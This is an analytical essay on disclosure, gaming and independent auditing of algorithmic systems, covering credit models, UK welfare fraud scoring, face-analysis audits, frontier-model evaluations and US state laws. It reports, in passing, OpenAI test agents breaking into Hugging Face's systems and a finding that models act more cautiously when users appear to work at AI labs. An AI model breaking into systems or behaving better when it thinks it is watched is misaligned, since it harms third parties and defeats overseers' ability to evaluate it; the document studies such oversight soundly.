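An auditor who publishes the photographs she used to test face-recognition products helps others check her work but exposes the people in them to a much larger audience. Companies can also train on the photographs and do well on the test without improving elsewhere. Raji and colleagues conclude that a good result in such an audit should never be enough to justify using a product.

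### Publication and confidential review compared

A confidential review exposes people to a much smaller audience than publication does, but the reviewer usually sees more about each of them. For the bank, the difference looks like this:

| Material | Exposure if the bank publishes it | Exposure if a reviewer sees it in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates by group | Neighbours may recognise someone in a very small group | The reviewer sees small groups but can merge them before publishing |
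| Precise explanations of decisions | Anyone can collect them and test for membership | The reviewer could do the same, but the bank knows who she is |
| Weights | Anyone can run unlimited tests, now or in ten years | The reviewer can run tests on the bank's computers while the bank keeps a log |
| Past borrowers' records without names | Anyone can try to match them with other information | Someone on the reviewer's staff may know a borrower, or a thief may copy the files |

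Rotterdam's mistake shows how much the risk of a disclosure depends on who receives the data. The city sent the data to one group of journalists, who could store it securely and promise to delete it. If the city had put the same file on its website, it could not have deleted the copies people made before it took the file down.

The mistake also shows that disclosure to a small audience can be unsafe, because the city did not know what it was sending. When a bank hires an auditor, the auditor's computers and employees can also leak the bank's records. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a secure enclave, a protected system where reviewers can run tests without taking data away. It can also remove names beforehand, since the auditor can count how often the bank refused women without knowing who they were.

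## How disclosure can help people game or attack a model

Companies and governments often keep decision rules secret because they fear people will game them. The harm from gaming depends on who changes their inputs and whether anything else about those people changes too.

### Gaming and improvement

Suppose the bank approves everyone who has a certain feature, such as a savings account with monthly deposits. Of 100 applicants, 60 have the feature, and 90% of those would repay a loan, compared with 50% of the other 40. The bank approves the 60, and 54 of them repay.

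The bank then publishes its rule. Twenty of the other 40 open an account and move the same money in and out every month. This doesn't improve their finances, so only half of them repay. The bank now approves 80 people, of whom 64 (54 + 10) repay, and the repayment rate falls from 90% to 80%. If all 40 did this, the rate would be 74%, the same as if the bank had lent to everybody.

But regular saving may give people a reserve for bad months. If it raises the repayment rate of the 20 newcomers to 90%, 18 of them repay. Together with the 54 others, that makes 72 of the 80, still 90%. The bank has lost nothing, and it has lent to 20 people it would otherwise have refused.

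Disclosure can help the bank even if nobody's finances change, through what economists call signalling. Suppose 20 of the 40 would certainly repay, the other 20 certainly would not, and only the reliable 20 bother to open an account. Then 74 of the 80 repay, or 92.5%.

### When gaming is possible

The law scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They ask how closely an input is tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to mistaken decisions. For the loan model, the answers might be:

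| Input | Tie to ability to repay | How an applicant could change it | Likely effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past | Strong | She can't | Little, though future applicants may pay on time |
| Current debts | Strong | By paying them off | Mostly real improvement |
| Income on a payslip | Strong if the payslip is genuine | By forging it | Gaming, unless the bank checks with the employer |
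| Number of text messages sent | Weak | By sending more | Gaming |

People can game a model without causing a mistaken decision. If a reliable borrower sends extra texts to get a loan that she would have repaid anyway, she has gamed the model, but the bank has made a good decision.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown. Strandburg told NYU Law that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy or how far anyone can explain an algorithm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that talk of gaming and trade secrets can hide self-serving motives.

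Still, gaming does happen. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to understate ownership by 16% in a later survey to look poorer. In such cases a government can check the answers or ask about something harder to hide, but both cost money.

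### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a rule loses when people know it. Kenyan lenders offer small loans through apps that score people by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that paid people according to what it predicted about them.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. In the early weeks, the app either paid people a fixed amount or paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. This showed the researchers how easily people could change each behaviour. Later, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if it classified the user as, for instance, a high earner.

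The researchers told some participants only the target and the reward, and gave others the exact formula and a calculator with sliders. One such formula, in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), started at 200 shillings, subtracted 1 for every ten texts sent and 1 for every ten evening texts, and added 5 for every ten calls made.

The researchers tested a standard rule and one that they had adjusted to allow for gaming. The main paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports the typical error, meaning how far the payments were from what people's real characteristics warranted:

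| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, give or take about 12 percentage points. The disclosed adjusted rule had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule (about 8% in the 2020 version of the paper). The adjusted rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when kept secret.

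The adjustment relies on a simple model of effort. Suppose a rule pays β cents for each extra text, and the effort of sending d extra texts is equivalent to losing (c/2)d² cents. The sender's net gain, βd − (c/2)d², is largest when d = β/c. Björkegren and colleagues estimated c at about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so a reward of one cent would bring about 29 extra texts but only about two extra calls.

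If everybody sent 29 extra texts, the researchers could subtract them. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as people at the 10th, so a disclosed rule partly measures skill at gaming. The adjusted rule therefore relies less on behaviour that people can easily change. When predicting income, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent and the adjusted rule about 0.1, while the reward for each call fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) had given a theoretical reason for this. If a decision-maker commits to underusing data that people can manipulate, people manipulate it less, and the decisions become more accurate overall.

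The 23% figure is a poor forecast of what would happen at a bank. Participants could game the rule but not improve their incomes by following it, because sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. The app also predicted income badly, explaining only about 3% of the differences between people, and participants saw the exact formula, which is much more than most banks would tell an applicant. On the other hand, a fraudster seeking a large loan would try harder than someone hoping for $10.

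The experiment also tested fixed rules, whereas many companies use models that keep learning from their customers. *AI in Action* (Waizmann, 2025) analyzes a theoretical model of this situation and finds that a firm makes more money in the long run if customers cannot see the algorithm's inputs. This result concerns the firm's profits, and customers' interests may differ.

### What people can learn by using the product

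When participants in Kenya did not know the formula, only 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when they knew it. But they had little chance to learn it by trial and error. Björkegren and colleagues also retell a Bloomberg story about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the lender's secret rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

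A published rule would have saved him those months. The risk of a disclosure therefore depends on how much time and money it saves an attacker, which depends largely on how much of each an attempt takes. Someone who wants to get past a chatbot's safeguards can try thousands of requests cheaply. Someone who wants to test the bank's loan model needs a plausible identity for every application, and the bank may notice. Secrecy therefore protects the loan model better than it protects the chatbot's safeguards, but honest applicants also learn less about the loan model, since they don't have 30 identities to test it with.

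A model's answers can also reveal a lot about how it works. If the bank showed applicants their exact probability of default, someone could work out the simple model's weights by submitting a few dozen invented applications. They would need many more if the bank only told applicants whether they were approved.

Competitors can copy a model in a similar way, by training an imitation on its answers. An imitation of a large language model usually reproduces only some of the original's abilities, so published weights would help a copier much more. Published weights also let attackers run the model on their own computers and look for weaknesses there, where the developer can't monitor them or block their accounts. A description of the model's purpose gives attackers almost no help.

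Details of safeguards fall between these extremes. An attacker gains little from reading that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons, because he can find this out with one question. A list of the exact requests that get past its filters could save him weeks of work, though the developer can at least fix the filters after such a leak.

Many companies keep their models secret and retrain them once people have learned to game them. This does not always work. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to illustrate the danger, the retrained rule kept switching between two bad versions because each update led people to game a different input.

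### Secrecy at the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has withheld information about a fraud-detection model, citing the fear that people would game it. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The model scores these requests and sends the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

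In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* page, the department refused to publish how the model worked or the results of its trials, saying fraudsters could use the information. It initially gave the same reason for refusing freedom of information requests about the model. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled on two of these requests, in April and August 2023. During both investigations, the department switched to arguing that answering would cost too much. The ICO accepted this, so it did not have to decide whether disclosure would have helped criminals.

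The First-tier Tribunal considered that question in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had asked in 2022 for the data protection assessments of the department's anti-fraud analytics. The department withheld them all, then released redacted versions during the ICO's investigation and revealed more, including risk scores, during the hearing.

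The tribunal let the department keep the rest secret. Everyone, including Hurfurt, agreed that cyber security details should stay secret. The tribunal also accepted that criminals would change their methods if they knew which areas an anti-fraud project covered.

There was little public evidence that such knowledge had ever helped criminals. The department described two large frauds, but the tribunal saw no suggestion that either group had known how the department processed data. One group used stolen identities, and the other made £53.9 million of false claims with fake documents, resubmitting rejected claims until they succeeded. When the tribunal asked for examples of criminals exploiting the department's information, one witness could not say whether any had involved non-public details of its systems. The department gave some of its other evidence in private. It also argued that criminals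 could piece together small disclosures, but it kept no register of what it had already released.

The tribunal found that most of the withheld text did not concern AI or bias, so the ruling gives little guidance on whether the department should publish fairness figures. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported on an internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, a parliamentary committee criticised the department, which then promised to publish such analysis.

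It did so in July 2025, in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). A referral counts as correct in these figures if staff then refused the advance:

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
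| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55–65 almost three times as often as those aged 35–44, but its flags for the older group were correct much less often. People it wrongly flagged were typically delayed by one day. The department decided to retrain the model but keep using it, since it found fraud about three times as effectively as random checks.

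A fraudster could learn from this table that a 40-year-old's stolen identity attracts less suspicion than a 60-year-old's, but not what other information the model uses or what to write in the claim. The department published the figures while the model was in use, so it apparently accepted the remaining risk.

The department has been less open since. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the rates by protected characteristic (a legal category such as age or sex). The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. This may be accurate, because the advances model sends requests to staff for review first, but the MP learned nothing about who gets flagged. The next month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit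 Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for review.

In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch complains that the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) withholds even the coding languages it uses. Withholding these is easier to defend than withholding information about bias, because attackers who learn what software a system uses may know of weaknesses in it.

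### Disclosures with little risk

Publishing a model's purpose, overall accuracy, error rates by group and appeal process carries little risk of gaming. Error rates summarise thousands of decisions and don't show which input to change, so a bank can't reasonably claim that publishing them would help people forge payslips.

Whether to disclose the names of the inputs is harder to decide, because applicants can change some inputs, such as how many texts they send, but not others, such as how many payments they have missed. Disclosure is riskiest for exact cutoffs, the weights on inputs that people can easily fake, and the triggers for fraud checks. Burt's warning that disclosure makes systems easier to attack applies best to these details. Even these need not stay secret permanently, since a bank could publish its old fraud checks once it has replaced them with different ones.

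## Whether reviewers stay independent and findings are acted on

Error rates by group are among the safest facts to publish. The best evidence that publishing them changes what companies do comes from face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose software is called Face++. Each product classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman.

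### Companies that an audit named

The usual test sets were unlikely to reveal a problem with darker skin, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the photographs by sex and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. The three products had error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

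Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini, in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), tested the three products again on the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | First test | August 2018 |
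|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The two companies it did not name were still about as bad as the named ones had been at the start.

Without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether they had been improving too. The named companies may also have tuned their products to photographs they expected critics to reuse. But Amazon's later record supports the idea that naming companies matters. Amazon also released an update after Raji and Buolamwini named it. When Raji and colleagues tested its product on photographs of celebrities, they found almost no gap in guessing people's sex but a large gap in guessing their ages, a gap that earlier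 audits had not publicised.

Twitter used software to crop pictures for previews, and the software was more likely to keep white faces in view than Black ones. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside researchers and Twitter's own staff both confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the software for most previews rather than just updating it.

These faults were easy to act on. A journalist could explain them in a sentence, outsiders could repeat the tests, and the companies could see that they needed to train on more varied photographs or drop the feature. But if a reviewer finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice after a long and unusual conversation, the developer may not know how to fix the problem without making the chatbot worse at other things.

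### What happens to findings about frontier models

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how often companies respond to findings about frontier models. Stephen Casper, who also led the paper against relying on black-box audits, co-wrote it. The study covers 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

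Most of the findings did not call for a response, but the team classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer, on the kinds of hazard that developers mention in their own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the team found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response by the company. The team documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

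The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. The study counted a response only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, described it in public and credited the finding. Suppose a university team shows that a chatbot's safeguards fail when people write in a rare language, and the company then adds a filter without telling anyone. The study would record no response. It would also record none if the company's next system card announced better safeguards for rare languages but did not mention the team.

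Companies can have good reasons to fix faults without announcing them. An announcement might show attackers where the weakness was, and the company's staff may have found the fault before the outsiders did. Lawyers may also advise a company not to admit that a product was dangerous, though this advice mainly protects the company.

Companies acted on somewhere between 14% and all of the significant findings, depending on how many of the 154 faults they fixed without saying so. Outsiders cannot tell which, and that is itself a problem. A hospital that reads about a dangerous fault in a model it uses has no way to find out whether the fault is still there. The Belfer team rightly concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify.

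The count could also overstate how often companies fix problems, because a public fix that credits the finding may not work. It may understate the response to recent findings, because those from August 2026 were less than four months old when the study came out. And it covers only published reports. When the British and American government institutes find a fault before release and the developer repairs it, the public may never hear of it. Companies may well act on these confidential findings most often, because a model is easier to change before release.

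The Belfer team compares AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, checking repairs and following up. In US transport, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one the board makes to the department. A similar rule would require AI companies to say publicly if they had decided not to fix a fault, though it would not force them to fix it.

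Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* reports Gabriel Alfour's view that voluntary responses are not enough. He argues that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them, and that no meaningful regulation yet stops or restricts a model because of its test results. The face-analysis companies are a partial counterexample, because they improved without a regulator making them. But newspapers had shown that their product was worse than a competitor's, and few customers choose a chatbot by its resistance to misuse.

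### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has tried to make audits and their publication compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use certain software to choose among job applicants or employees. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the software. The city can fine them if they don't.

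The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the software selects most often. If the software recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

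For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers call this result "null compliance" because a missing audit report does not show whether an employer has broken the law. Some employers may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. For example, if recruiters give the software's score no more weight than the interview, the employer can reasonably decide that it needs no audit, and it does not have to tell anyone about this decision.

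Nearly all the audits that employers posted reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but the same discretion could produce this result even if much of it was unfair. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 20 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If those 20 then decide that the law does not cover their software, the public sees only the 80 audits that found no problem. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, chose which companies to test and would have published whatever they found.

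Cen and Alur also note that an employer may leave data from certain periods out of an audit as long as it discloses this. The rules do not specify how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits made under the law and found problems with the data, the range of groups covered and the choice of measures. They work for Eticas, a company that has built software for these audits, so they have practical knowledge of the law but also an interest in seeing other cities copy it.

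In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The audit found that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the department is unlikely to have looked closely.

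DiNapoli's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), describes the same weakness that the student investigators found. The department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so the department is least likely to hear about the employers most worth investigating.

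The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. A new count of posted audits would show whether stricter enforcement has made a difference. But employers could still decide that their software falls outside the law. A more useful change would be to require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it has no audit, why not. An employer that posted nothing would then be breaking the law, which an inspector could confirm in a few minutes.

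### The terms of the Hugging Face review

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The law did not require this review, so its terms depended on what OpenAI would accept.

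Three researchers did the work and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal and colleagues. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes the researchers as saying they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

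The restriction to the seven questions may have mattered most. Investigators usually learn what to ask by looking around. An auditor at the bank who had agreed to study only the approval rates of men and women might notice that nobody from one district ever got a loan, but she would have no right to ask why. Six days also leave little time to re-interview a witness whose account doesn't match the files.

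The period under review was also narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on events between 7 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the events leading up to the incident began in May, and that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. Outsiders examined the agents' behavior much more closely than the company's, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for the earlier months and for why the company took so long to notice.

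OpenAI's power to redact seems to have been less of a problem in practice than it sounds. The reviewers stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Every redacted report should include a statement like this, so that readers know whether the redactions matter. But reviewers can only vouch for material they saw, so the statement would not cover an important file that OpenAI had failed to show them.

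There is still a good case for accepting such terms, because OpenAI might have refused any access if the reviewers had insisted on unlimited access. METR thanked OpenAI for arranging conversations with staff and for providing about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, which companies rarely show outsiders. It called this "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". The reviewers published 91 pages on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility. A formal accident investigation often takes a year or more, and by then the company would have replaced the models.

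Reviewers who praise a company may be hoping for another invitation, so their praise is weak evidence that the terms were good. The records and the speed are better evidence that the review was worth doing. The danger is that the next company will offer six days and seven questions because OpenAI did. Casper and colleagues had the same worry about black-box audits. METR reduced that danger by stating the limits of its work, which lets critics object to the terms without dismissing the findings.

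OpenAI already had control over publication before this incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for outside evaluators of its model GPT-5. They could publish freely about tests they ran on the released model. They needed the company's approval to publish anything based on their access before release, because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. METR did publish its full report on GPT-5. But under such terms, evaluators need permission to report the findings that the public could not have learned without them.

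### The letter on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. The leaders of several competitors also called for this. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI models, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms for such arrangements. More than 100 people signed it, including Buolamwini, Casper and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

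Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst risks may arise then. An embedded evaluator could also look into whether the company monitors all uses of the model and how it reacts to warning signs, which a test of the model cannot show. Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument.

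The letter's main conditions leave companies some freedom:

| Subject | What the letter asks for | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No payment or reward that depends on the findings | Pay a fixed fee |
| Conflicts of interest | No ownership or control by a frontier AI company, no other significant business with one, and disclosure of other conflicts | Offer the evaluator's staff jobs |
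| Editorial control | The evaluator decides what its report says | Redact some details for a limited time |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives bad news | Find another reason not to invite the evaluator back |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who assess risks, and private talks with employees | Withhold customers' sensitive data |

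The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Evaluators should be able to contact the company's board directly.

The condition on pay is weaker than some evaluators' own rules. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. The institute is led by Miles Brundage, whose proposal for frontier AI audits includes some of the same safeguards. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a compromise in which non-profit auditors take money from companies, governments and donors, depend on no single funder, and give the companies no board seats. An evaluator whose largest client pays it every year has an obvious reason to stay on good terms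 with that client, even if the fee is fixed and does not formally depend on the findings.

Under the letter, a company could redact details only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei proposed that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, proprietary or legally privileged information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Legal privilege, which generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, is not on the letter's list. This omission is sensible because a company that expected embarrassing results could otherwise ask its lawyers to commission the analysis and then claim that it was privileged.

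The condition on retaliation addresses an existing problem, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies suspend researchers who report flaws. An embedded evaluator has more to lose than an outsider whose account is suspended, because the evaluator cannot work at all without access.

### Doubts about embedding

Krywko spoke to two critics who doubt that people can work inside a company and stay independent of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, expects that auditors with a badge and a desk will go to the Friday drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

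But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because they couldn't get anything done with documents alone, even a million of them. It is hard to interview engineers every week without getting to know them. Financial auditors have the same problem, and US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. AI evaluators could rotate their staff too, perhaps more often, since a year is a long time in AI development. Having several organisations in each company, as the letter proposes, would also help, because if one went easy on the company, another might contradict it.

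Embedding may even affect how the models behave. Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but evaluators who work from a company account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

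*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the organisation behind the letter, have substantial ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their charitable foundations and staff who move between evaluators and companies. The letter recommends AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example. By Bak-Coleman's reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a company's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

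Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. An investor in the company funds the new organisation through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he decides to write a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluation like this could count as independent under the standard.

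The example shows what a weak rule could allow, but it does not show that any evaluator has softened a finding. A commenter on Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* replied similarly to complaints about staff who move between evaluators and the AI industry. Financial regulators also hire from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it. The commenter thought it fairer to criticise particular decisions than to infer bad conduct from someone's associations, and was more worried that evaluators might stay silent for fear of losing access to models.

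That fear is harder to deal with than old jobs or shares, which an evaluator can disclose or give up. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 cannot prevent companies from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The letter's protections against lawsuits and loss of funding don't fully prevent this, because a company can always say it chose someone better qualified. Evaluators would have much less to fear if a regulator assigned them to companies, or if companies had to give public reasons for ending an arrangement early.

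The letter's conditions on pay, editing and access are meant to produce honest findings, but none of its numbered conditions requires a company to respond to those findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about how to develop frontier models. An embedded evaluator with complete editorial freedom could still publish a warning that the company never answers. The signatories say that their list is not comprehensive, and a duty to answer each serious finding in public would be a natural addition. A company could keep the details of a fix secret for as long as attackers might use them, but it would have to say whether it accepted the finding and when it expected to finish the fix.

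## Laws and methods that show reviewers more than the public

In most of the reviews described so far, the company decided what outsiders could see. Three American states and the EU now decide some of this by law. Their rules set out what a developer must publish about a model, what it must show only to officials or auditors, and what it may withhold.

### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. All three apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

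The laws mainly concern catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. These laws do not help an applicant unfairly rejected by a bank's loan model, because the model uses far too little computing power to be covered and an unfair refusal is not catastrophic in this sense.

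The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, which model abilities would worry it, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card.

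Other information goes only to the state. Every three months or so, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Nobody can obtain these documents through a public records request, because the legislature thought publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

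Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as they can without giving away the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But no clause requires them to show the full text to anyone, so if a company removes a page and cites trade secrets, an official can't easily tell whether the page contained any.

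New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's rules on publication and redaction almost word for word, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. The clause that exempts the summaries about internal use from public records requests refers to the wrong section of the Act, probably by mistake, and someone may test this in court.

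From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and to any other material the auditor reasonably needs. But the developer may require the auditor to read the files on company premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Because the audit covers the rules on redaction, someone outside the company can check whether information redacted as a trade secret actually qualifies.

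Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the Act again allows the developer to redact it. A private auditor whom the company chose and pays may therefore know more than the officials who enforce the law. The Act does not require the developer to give officials an unredacted report, though its drafters seem to have expected that officials might obtain one, because it exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the state from public records requests.

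To keep audits independent, the Act prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit firm must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. These rules don't clearly exclude a firm that helped write the developer's safety framework a year earlier, although the audit report must list conflicts of interest.

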